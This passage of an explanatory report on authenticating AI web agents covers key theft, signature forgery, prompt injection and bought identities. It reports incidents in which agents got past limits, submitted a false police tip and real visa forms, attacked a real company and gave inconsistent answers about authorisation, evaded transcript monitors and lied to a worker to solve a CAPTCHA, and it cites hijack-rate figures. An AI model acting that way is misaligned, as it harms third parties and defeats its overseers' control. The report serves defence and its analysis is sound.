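5. The site checks all of this and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.
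6. If the agent wants to publish a new version, the authenticator sends that exact action to Dana's phone. Her approval covers that action only.

The fresh value in step 4 prevents an intruder from stockpiling signatures. The counter helps detect a copied key. If two copies are in use, one will eventually present a number that the site has already seen, and the site will revoke the credential.

Sites could base their rules on how well the hardware protects the key. The design has four levels. AL0, the lowest, covers keys kept in ordinary software, and AL3, the highest, covers hardware that protects the key and also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. A laptop with a security chip would usually reach AL2. A package library might accept bug reports at AL0 but require AL2 and a person's approval for a new release.

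Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the Nx thefts, because the machines would have had no usable credentials on disk. It probably would have protected the 14 user credentials in July too, since a key inside someone's laptop can't end up in a public dataset. It would have done less to protect the signing keys at Hugging Face and OpenAI, which belonged to the services that issued tokens rather than to agents. The companies would have had to protect those keys separately.

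These are predictions about a design that Ganesan has not yet fully built, and the security analysis is informal. The design also has the limit described above. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request, so someone with administrator rights can get around the check. A high-risk action would still need approval from Dana's phone, but she might approve it out of habit.

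Hardware evidence doesn't show that an agent is honest either. A rogue agent on a hacked laptop can create a new key in the laptop's genuine security chip, and that key qualifies for AL2. But the agent lacks a person with a passkey and an account at the site. The design makes an existing agent's identity hard to steal, but who can get a new one still depends on the account provider's checks.

### Forging a signature without the key

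A rogue agent doesn't need the key if the software that checks signatures is flawed. On 26 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, along with a genuine token of another kind. Artifactory returned a new administrator token with a valid signature instead of rejecting the forgery. Attackers have exploited flaws like this for years. Websites can reduce the risk by using well-tested software and sending it invalid signatures to check that it rejects them.

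An attacker can also change the key directory. If they can edit the files at shopbot.example, they can add their own public key to Shopbot's list and sign with the matching secret key. Keeping Shopbot's real key in the best hardware available wouldn't prevent this. Operators should protect the directory as carefully as the key and set up an alert for any change to it.

Faulty signing software can also reveal the key. In ECDSA, a common type of elliptic-curve signature, the software picks a secret random number for each signature. Each signature gives an observer one equation with two unknowns, the random number and the signing key. If the software uses the same random number twice, the observer has two equations in the same unknowns and can solve them with school algebra. Hackers recovered a signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 this way in 2010. The Ed25519 signature scheme avoids this mistake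 by calculating the number from the key and the message.

An attacker who can do none of this has to break the mathematics behind the signatures. That was easy with the toy key in the "bid 2" example. No published method can do it for real keys in practical time, but better methods may exist.

AI models have begun to find weaknesses in signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can check that it recovers keys and signs messages of the attacker's choice. No production system used HAWK, so the attack did not compromise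 any keys in use.

### The December 2026 findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that each company had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply patch them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. The companies are withholding their methods.

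The statement doesn't name an algorithm, which matters because agents' signatures rely on only a few. Web Bot Auth operators commonly use Ed25519 and many passkeys use ECDSA, both of which are based on elliptic curves. HTTP Message Signatures also allows RSA.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards are affected. They also haven't said whether the findings only weaken the mathematical assumptions or break them completely. Fears that RSA or elliptic curves have been broken are therefore speculation, though the joint statement doesn't rule out that either is affected.

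The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December that are hard to reconcile. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

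A "weakness" in a signature scheme can be anything from harmless to disastrous. Forging an Ed25519 signature by the best published method takes roughly 2^128 steps, which would take about 11 trillion years on a computer that did a billion billion steps a second. A method a million times faster would still take about 11 million years, so Shopbot could carry on as before. But if a method needed only 2^64 steps, the same computer could forge a signature in about 18 seconds.

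A practical break of Ed25519 would be much worse for websites than any theft. A thief gets one operator's key, and the operator can replace it. Someone who could break the algorithm could pose as any operator that used it, because they would need only the public keys, which operators publish in their directories. Switching to new keys of the same type would not help, nor would keeping them in hardware.

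None of this means that a rogue agent can do it today. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also acknowledge that labs outside the United States are doing research. The statement is no reason for a website to stop accepting signatures, but it is a reason to find out how quickly the site could switch to another type.

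### Moving agents to post-quantum signatures

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard that NIST published in 2024. It uses lattice cryptography, which relies on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. Researchers are also using AI to attack lattice cryptography. Johnson reports that a separate Anthropic paper describes theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though they are not serious enough to stop using the algorithms.

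It is unclear when agents will switch to post-quantum signatures. The original list of signature types in HTTP Message Signatures doesn't include any, although the IETF can add them. An IETF group has worked on how to write ML-DSA keys in the format that key directories use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. That may include the key that signs ChatGPT agent's requests, but their statement doesn't mention agents.

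The larger signatures will be a nuisance. An Ed25519 signature takes up 88 characters in a request header, while the smallest version of ML-DSA takes more than 3,200. Some web servers refuse requests whose headers exceed about 8,000 characters, so a request with two or three signatures could fail. Public keys are larger too, so the directory of 10,000 customer keys described earlier would grow from 1.5 megabytes to about 19.

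Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption in one respect. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption, but a forged signature on a request that expired last year is useless. Operators can therefore wait longer to replace signatures, provided they finish before anyone can forge the old type.

During the changeover, Shopbot would probably publish both an Ed25519 key and an ML-DSA key, because some sites will support only Ed25519. A forger who could break Ed25519 could therefore still forge Shopbot's signatures. Shopbot's customers would remain at risk until Shopbot removed the old key from its directory and sites deleted their stored copies.

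## When a credentialed agent is hijacked or misbehaves

Even if nobody steals or forges a signing key, Shopbot's own agent can make a harmful request and sign it correctly. Someone may have hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The agent may also exceed its limits without outside interference.

### Why the signature is still valid

A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of any page it opens as one text. Developers train models to follow the rules and the request, and to treat the page only as information. Training makes this likely but can't guarantee it, so a model sometimes follows instructions that a page's author wrote into the page.

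Suppose Dana asks Shopbot's agent to look for a lens on Swapyard, a second-hand marketplace, and to ask sellers about scratches. The agent uses her Swapyard account, which contains her home address and phone number.

1. The agent opens several listings. In one of them, the seller has included text that human visitors can't see.
2. The agent's software passes the whole listing to the model. The hidden text asks for the buyer's address and phone number, as if this were a normal part of buying.
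3. The model treats this as a step in its task and writes the seller a message containing both.
4. Shopbot's software signs the message, as it signs every request.
5. Swapyard checks the signature, which is valid, and Dana's permission, which lets the agent write to sellers. It delivers the message.

Swapyard's checks all gave the right answer. The request did come from Shopbot, nobody altered it on the way, and Dana had allowed messages. She might even have wanted to send this one if, say, she had already bought the lens and needed it delivered. The wanted and unwanted messages could be identical, so Swapyard can't tell them apart from the request alone. It would need to know why the agent wrote the message. Signing more of the request, shortening its expiry time or moving the key into hardware wouldn't help.

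Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into using it for them. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) connect the problem to AI agents and argue that even a genuine delegation of authority doesn't show that a particular request is authorised.

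Identification can help a hijacker. In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described a hostile page that posed as an authentication check for AI assistants and got Claude's page-fetching tool to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. The page showed its hostile text only to visitors whose user-agent string identified them as Claude, so other visitors were less likely to spot it. An attacker could select targets more reliably by cryptographic signature, which is harder to fake. Researchers looking for such pages would then see harmless versions unless an agent's operator signed their requests.

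### Measured hijack rates

To measure how easily an agent can be hijacked, testers give it an ordinary task, plant hostile instructions in something it will read, and count how often it follows them. The result depends on how good the attacks are, how many tries the attacker gets and which defences are running, so percentages from different tests are hard to compare.

The figures below come from 2025. Developers have since released several generations of models, so these aren't estimates for today's agents, but they show how much the test conditions matter.

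Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios before a trial in August 2025. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra defences and 11.2% of the time with them. That November, Anthropic reported that an adaptive automated attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with newer defences, and said that even this rate was a meaningful risk.

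Outside testers found that stronger attacks could succeed far more often. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best new attack the testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. In a public competition that spring, which the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, using both direct requests and hidden instructions. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, about 3%.

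When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it also published results from a Gray Swan benchmark that counts how often at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Anthropic had an interest in publishing a comparison in which its own model did best. But the attack success rates for all three models rise steeply with the number of attempts, and an attacker who controls a website can usually try more than once.

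### What repetition does to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt and is over 99% after 1,000.

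Real hijacking attempts are often not independent. If attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had been independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates in the benchmark were 33.6% and 63.0%. A likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit and others almost impossible, so later attempts mostly fail in the same places as earlier ones. In an extreme case, one page in 200 might hijack the agent every time and the other 199 never. The average success rate would still be 0.5%, but showing the agent one of those 199 pages 200 times would not hijack it.

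An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, but operators can make that learning harder. If Shopbot detects hostile text in one Swapyard listing, for example, it can keep all its agents away from that seller, which leaves the attacker with fewer tries.

The expected number of hijacked agents also matters for operators with many customers. If 10,000 agents open a hostile page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, an average of 50 will obey, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the agents all run on the same model, the hijackings may come in bursts. Shopbot might have almost none for months, then thousands in a day after an attacker finds wording that works.

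### When nobody has hijacked the agent

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes harm that Claude models caused without an attacker's involvement. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

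In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers.

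According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after the practice websites they were meant to use failed to load. This is probably the case Fortune describes, in which a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before the last step.

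Anthropic judged that all these cases had little real-world effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs it had reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often such cases occur.

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. The distinction matters more to a developer trying to correct the model than to a website.

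### The assessment of the July incidents

In September, Anthropic published a longer study of the hacking exercises it had disclosed in July, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI. The study added a fourth incident that Anthropic had found since. In all four, the model had internet access by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

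One incident is especially relevant to credentialed agents because it concerned permission. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. It failed, then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. When the researchers later asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that it had no authorisation.

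The researchers also replayed parts of the run with small changes. In unchanged replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed an established business made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. A firmer note in the model's instructions cut the rate to zero.

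A website could therefore try stating on its forms what agents may not do, which takes almost no effort. A line barring automated tips might have stopped Haiku 4.5 in July. The effect probably varies by model, because similar changes to the Mythos 5 run made little difference until the evidence was unmistakable. Notices also protect poorly against hijacking, because the hijacker can write a notice too.

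In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It later broke into a third party's machine and collected credentials. Operators should make sure that an agent has a working way to abort a task.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, it counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly labelled some part of the situation as fake.

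Tests on the real internet are more worrying, though still artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of UK AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The fake identities described earlier came from this work. An agent that compares lens prices has much less reason to break into anything, so we shouldn't expect one in five of Shopbot's runs to go wrong.

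### Narrow permissions and spending caps

Shopbot can limit the harm by giving its agent fewer powers. The Swapyard hijacker needed an agent that read strangers' text, had access to private information and could send it out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one part prevents the theft. If Swapyard had let the agent write messages but kept Dana's address from it, the hijacked agent would have had no address to send.

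Blocking every way for data to leave is harder than it seems. In the case Willison described, the tool only fetched pages, but the attackers learned the user's details from the addresses it fetched. The link-shortening cases show that a model may get around a limit on fetching even without an attacker. Separate software should therefore enforce these limits, since a hijacked or persistent model may disregard an instruction.

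Anthropic's browser agent has limits of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent may not trade stocks, bypass CAPTCHAs or enter sensitive data. A password manager can fill in logins directly, so the model never receives the password. Anthropic also advises people to use a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The agent can do less under these limits. If it can't enter sensitive data, Dana will have to finish many forms herself.

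For an agent that misbehaves on its own, a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. The instructions given to Haiku 4.5 forbade several things but did not mention submitting forms. If the agent had been allowed only to read pages by default, the same oversight would have left the test unfinished, but the agent would not have sent a tip to the police.

Spending caps, such as the limits on Dana's payment token, reduce how much a hijacker can take. If an attacker uses a hostile page to hijack 50 agents that can each spend $200, the attacker can take up to $10,000. A $20 cap reduces that to $1,000, which may be less than the attack cost to prepare. The lower cap would also stop Dana's agent from buying the $180 lens unless she gave new permission. Caps don't prevent harms like her stolen address or the false tip, because neither involved a payment.

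### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop both hijacked and misbehaving agents. If Shopbot had asked Dana, "Send your address and phone number to this seller?", she would probably have refused. Someone asked to approve an invented eyewitness account would presumably have refused too. The approval screen must show the actual message and recipient, not just the agent's summary, because hidden text can influence the summary too.

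The approval must also apply only to the exact request that Dana saw. Otherwise an agent could get approval for a harmless message and send a different one. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández compare this to an old class of software flaw in which something changes between the check and its use. Swapyard can prevent the switch by having Dana's phone sign a digest of the approved message, then checking that the message it receives matches the digest.

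Approval takes time, and people stop reading requests if they see too many. Suppose Shopbot's agent asks Dana 30 times a day and she spends ten seconds on each request. That is only five minutes of her time, but the agent may wait for hours while she is asleep or in a meeting. If one request a year is hostile, she will see about 11,000 harmless ones that year, and she will probably be approving requests without looking by the time the hostile one arrives. If the agent asks only about serious actions, perhaps three times a week, she will see about 155 harmless requests for each hostile one.

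Narrow permissions help here too, because the agent doesn't need to ask for approval before actions that can do little damage. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that confining its coding agent to certain files and network addresses had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

Software can also review actions and consult a person only when something looks wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on records of the July incidents and found that it would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The research model's actions may have looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

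Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. With the internal research model, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. An operator could therefore run such a monitor twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and investigate if either check raises an alarm. This would cost more and produce more false alarms.

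A refusal may not be enough, because in Anthropic's limited tests, Mythos 5 often responded to one by trying something similar. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter classifier for the company's own tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Shopbot could do the same when its agent tries to send private data to a stranger, but each false alarm would leave a customer with an unfinished task.

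### Signed statements of what the user asked for

Dana could also sign her instructions, as she does for some card payments. Suppose she signs the instruction "ask Swapyard sellers about scratches on lenses under $200". Swapyard could compare each message with that instruction and hold back any that contains an address. But if a language model makes the comparison, it may also be open to hijacking. As with card payments, a vague instruction such as "help me buy a lens" would offer little protection.

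Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose a more exact check. For every request, the agent's software would produce a cryptographic proof linking the agent, the exact request, its circumstances and a policy that the request satisfies. The site could verify the proof without seeing the private details behind it. Their working prototype covers only part of this and leaves out the circumstances. They also leave open how to prove that the agent's final action is the one that was authorised.

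Such a proof would stop the hijacked message only if the policy prohibited it. If the policy allows the agent to write to sellers, the message complies and the proof is valid. A narrower policy, such as "no addresses or phone numbers before a purchase", would block the message, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

Signed instructions would have been even less useful against the false tip. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and carry them out on random pages, and had not forbidden it from using forms. Even if Anthropic had signed those instructions in full, sending the tip might still have complied with them. Signing helps when an agent departs from clear instructions, but it can't correct instructions that are too broad.

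### What authentication still adds

A signature gives the site someone to contact when these limits fail. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had carried a signature from Anthropic and the site had checked it, staff who looked in the spam folder could have seen that an agent had sent it and whom to ask about it.

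A report from a website also helps the operator protect others. If Swapyard tells Shopbot which message was harmful, Shopbot can find the run in its logs, see which listing the agent had read, and warn other customers who visited it. The signature doesn't identify the hijacker, but Swapyard can investigate the seller's account.

Sites also need a way to hold operators accountable when those operators don't report their own agents' misbehaviour. Cross reports that the White House responded to the October disclosures by demanding that AI companies reveal unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Anthropic could notify the agencies because it had kept transcripts and searched them. A less careful operator might never find the problem, or might not report it. Signed requests give a site its own evidence of where the traffic came from.

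That evidence can settle a dispute only if the signature covers the content of the request. If it covers only the domain, Shopbot could claim that the message with Dana's address was a replay. Swapyard should therefore require agents to sign a digest of anything they submit, even though this will turn away agents that sign only the domain.

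## Screening out rented and bought identities

A rogue agent doesn't have to steal Shopbot's key or hijack Shopbot's agent if it can get a valid credential of its own. No operator would find a key missing and no customer would complain about a hijacked agent, so a website would depend on how well the issuer had checked the applicant. The agent, or a person working with it, could get a credential in four ways:

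| Way in | Check that stands in the way | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Register a domain and publish a key there | The registrar wants payment and a working email address or phone number | It says little about who the buyer is |
| Open an account on a platform that signs for its customers | The platform's sign-up check, sometimes with an identity document | The details may belong to somebody else |
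| Pay a real person or company to front for the agent | A know-your-customer check (KYC) | The person or company is genuine and passes |
| Buy a ready-made account from a reseller | None at the sale, unless the issuer repeats its check | Somebody else has already passed |

A domain costs about $10 a year, but a site that accepts only approved signers will reject the agent. The other three ways usually cost more because they also give the agent some of the trust that sites already place in a platform, a person or a company.

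### What issuers ask of applicants

Cloudflare reviews the operators on its list, but its published rules cover how a bot identifies itself and behaves, not who owns it. If Cloudflare rejects an application, its dashboard shows the operator the reason. An earlier version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. A rogue agent could have met that traffic requirement by making one request every 86 seconds, spread across those domains.

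A site that accepts a signing platform relies on that platform to check its customers, which Cloudflare calls "transitive trust". Customers have to contact Browserbase's staff to get its verified browsers, but the company's announcement doesn't list what the staff ask. Amazon's hosted browser requires an Amazon Web Services account. Applicants normally need an email address, a phone number and a payment card to open one, and a criminal can buy all three.

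Visa asks for more, requiring agent companies to provide a legal name, a website, and a tax number or banking relationship. A rogue agent would therefore have to find a registered company or set one up.

OpenAI and Anthropic check identity documents for some customers. OpenAI compares the photo on a government-issued document with a selfie and rejects scans, screenshots and digital copies. Anthropic's *Identity verification* page has similar rules and also excludes mobile driving licences and student cards. These rules are meant to stop someone who has only a stolen picture of a passport from passing the check.

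Many users never face these checks. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI's check is for organisations that want advanced models on its developer platform, and an applicant that fails keeps its existing access. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic introduced its check in April 2026 for only a few uses. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account may therefore be able to send out an agent whose requests are signed without showing an identity document.

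### How far AI agents get on their own

When Claude Mythos 5 opened its PyPI account, it couldn't pay for a phone number, so it switched to a less demanding email provider. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also reports that the agent had first looked for a free phone number service and was running without the safeguards Anthropic adds for public use. PyPI could have prevented this workaround by requiring a phone number itself, but that would also have shut out honest programmers who don't want to give one.

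PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but by then a security company's malware scanner had run it. The package collected the scanner's credentials, and the agent used them to get further into that company's systems. An account can therefore be useful to an agent even if it lasts only an hour, and a slow investigation into who opened this one would have come too late.

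RepliBench, UK AISI's set of self-replication tests, is a more systematic measure because it includes KYC checks. When UK AISI first published it in April 2025, the models it had tested struggled with those checks.

UK AISI's report from later that year shows fast improvement overall. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The report gives no separate score for KYC, and a model could score above 60% while failing every identity check. For example, a model that always completed seven of the eleven tasks and always failed the other four would score 64%.

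The tasks are also simplified versions of what an agent would face outside a test. There doesn't seem to be a newer public score for KYC. Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so issuers shouldn't rely on the weakness that UK AISI found then.

### Fooling a live video check

Some issuers ask applicants to appear on camera with their documents. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested a man for allegedly trying to get through such checks at a company that issues digital certificates for legally recognised signatures. Police say he made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people. He used software that replaced his face with someone else's, and a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of genuine documents. The software briefly glitched, and the camera recorded his real face.

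A runaway agent could operate face-changing software, but it couldn't physically present a forged card. It would have to replace the camera feed with entirely synthetic video or find a person to help. Issuers can make synthetic video harder to produce by asking for unpredictable movements, such as passing a hand in front of the face.

Requiring a phone number did not stop the man in Spain, who had 24 devices with more than 320 phone lines, many of them in the names of people whose identities he had stolen. SC Media gives the number of attempts but not how many succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often video checks fail.

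### People who lend their identities

A rogue agent, or whoever runs it, can pay a real person to take the identity check instead of forging an identity. North Korean IT workers have done this for years to get remote jobs at American companies, and US court cases give some idea of the price.

In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three men who had lent their identities to such workers. The men kept the employers' laptops at their homes, so that the work seemed to come from the United States, and two of them took drug tests for the workers. One man earned at least $51,397, and the other two earned at least $4,500 and $3,450. Their known earnings were around 5% of the roughly $1.28 million the employers paid in wages.

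In another case, a Maryland man held up his own driving licence and US passport during a video interview. He got jobs at 13 companies, which paid more than $970,000 in all, and people overseas did the work. Because the documents were genuine and belonged to him, a better camera or forgery test would have made no difference.

Renting an identity for an agent's account could be much cheaper, because the lender might need only a few minutes in front of a camera. The lender also wouldn't have to know that the customer was an AI agent. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a worker on the freelancing site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the browser for it, but today's agents can operate one themselves.

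An issuer can make lending an identity less convenient by repeating the check. If Browserbase asked for a new selfie whenever an account changed its behaviour, a lender would have to stay available and would probably want more money. Repeated checks won't catch a lender who is happy to come back, but they work better against a person who sold an account once and has lost touch with the buyer.

Companies can lend their identities too. Suppose the owner of a small firm with a clean tax record agrees to register someone else's agent for $2,000. The firm's name, website and tax number pass the issuer's checks because they are real. The issuer could also ask what the agent is for and compare the answer with the firm's business. A bakery, for example, has little reason to run 5,000 browsers. But a dishonest owner can prepare a plausible answer, and an issuer that demanded strong evidence would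 turn away honest firms trying something new.

### Accounts for sale in bulk

Some resellers run thousands of accounts at once and sell access to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, got access to Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, to train their own models on its answers. The three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account.

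One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaigns harder to detect.

Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most often. Many issuers would want to make their checks easier for students or small companies, but those that do should therefore expect fraudulent applicants to pose as either.

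These accounts gave buyers access to a model, but not a signature that websites accept. A reseller could rent out accounts on a signing browser platform in much the same way. A rogue agent would pay the reseller and never deal with the platform. The agents described earlier that store their character in text files could also get the model access they need from a reseller.

### The trade in code-signing certificates

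The closest precedent for a market in agent credentials is the trade in code-signing certificates. Software companies sign their programs so that Windows can show users who made them. A certificate authority checks each applicant's identity before issuing a certificate that ties the applicant to a signing key. Malware with a valid signature sets off fewer warnings, so criminals will pay for a certificate in someone else's name.

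*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) found that stolen keys were the larger problem, with 72 certificates whose keys had probably been compromised and 27 that authorities had issued to criminals impersonating real companies.

In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) concluded that buying certificates had already become more common among criminals than stealing them. They searched 28 forums and found four main sellers, who all claimed to get new certificates directly from certificate authorities. One seller opened an online shop, and the researchers checked its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 certificates for $16,150, often within a day of listing them.

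They also matched five certificates from signed malware to the shop's stock by issue date, issuing authority and publisher's country. The publishers were young British companies, some only about a month old when they got their certificates, and most didn't mainly make software. Somebody had either set up shell companies or impersonated real ones, and the certificate authorities' checks hadn't caught it.

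| When | What the buyer got | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Standard certificate | $350–500 |
| 2017 | Standard certificate with a good reputation | $800 |
| 2016–17 | Certificate with stricter checks (extended validation) | $1,600–3,000 |
| 2025–26 | Access to the Fox Tempest signing service | $5,000–9,000 |

The stricter check made a certificate roughly five times as expensive. The seller had to post the buyer a hardware device that holds the key, which probably accounts for part of the increase. The device prevents a thief from copying the key, but its owner can still sell the device itself.

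One seller charged twice as much for a certificate that already had a good reputation with Microsoft's SmartScreen, which warns users about unfamiliar programs. The seller said that building such a reputation took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software. Websites that trust agents with a long, clean record should expect a similar market in old accounts. The issuer should reset an account's record when the account changes hands, but it can do so only if it notices the sale.

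From at least May 2025, the Fox Tempest group sold a service that let criminals upload malware to its website and get it back with a valid signature. It abused Artifact Signing, through which Microsoft gives developers certificates valid for 72 hours. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity check. Some of the signed malware posed as Microsoft Teams and led to ransomware attacks.

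The group created more than a thousand certificates through hundreds of Microsoft accounts. The certificates' short lifetimes gave little protection, because an attacker who controls an approved account can get another certificate. Similarly, a rogue agent with its own account on a signing platform could keep getting new signatures, even if each lasted only a minute.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined malicious software collected up to October 2024. Microsoft's share of the abused certificates was so far below its share of the market that they suggested it might be very effective at preventing abuse. Fox Tempest was selling its service within eight months of that date. An issuer's low rate of abuse may mean only that nobody has yet started selling a way past its checks.

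The largest study so far covered 43,286 abused certificates. Trusted authorities had issued 23,252 of these, and the researchers could tell how the abuser got 602 of them. In 284 cases the abuser had stolen a key, and in 318 they had applied with a stolen or invented identity. The mix could differ among the remaining certificates, but stronger key protection would leave much of this problem in place.

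Abusers also reused their identities. In 1,255 groups of related certificates, the same holder seemed to have certificates from more than one authority. Some applicants made tiny changes to a company's name, such as replacing a capital I with a lowercase l. After the authority Sectigo revoked one attacker's two earliest certificates, the attacker got 16 more from it under fake identities.

Agent issuers could avoid the simplest of these mistakes by comparing applicants' tax numbers instead of their names. They could also share lists of rejected applicants, but then every issuer using the list would reject an honest company that was listed by mistake.

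Code signing is an imperfect precedent for agent credentials. A signed program can spread to thousands of computers and keep its signature for years, whereas a site can check an agent's credential at every visit, which gives it more chances to catch a bought identity. But certificate authorities have been checking applicants under common rules for decades, and agent platforms have no such rules yet.

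### When a bought identity pays

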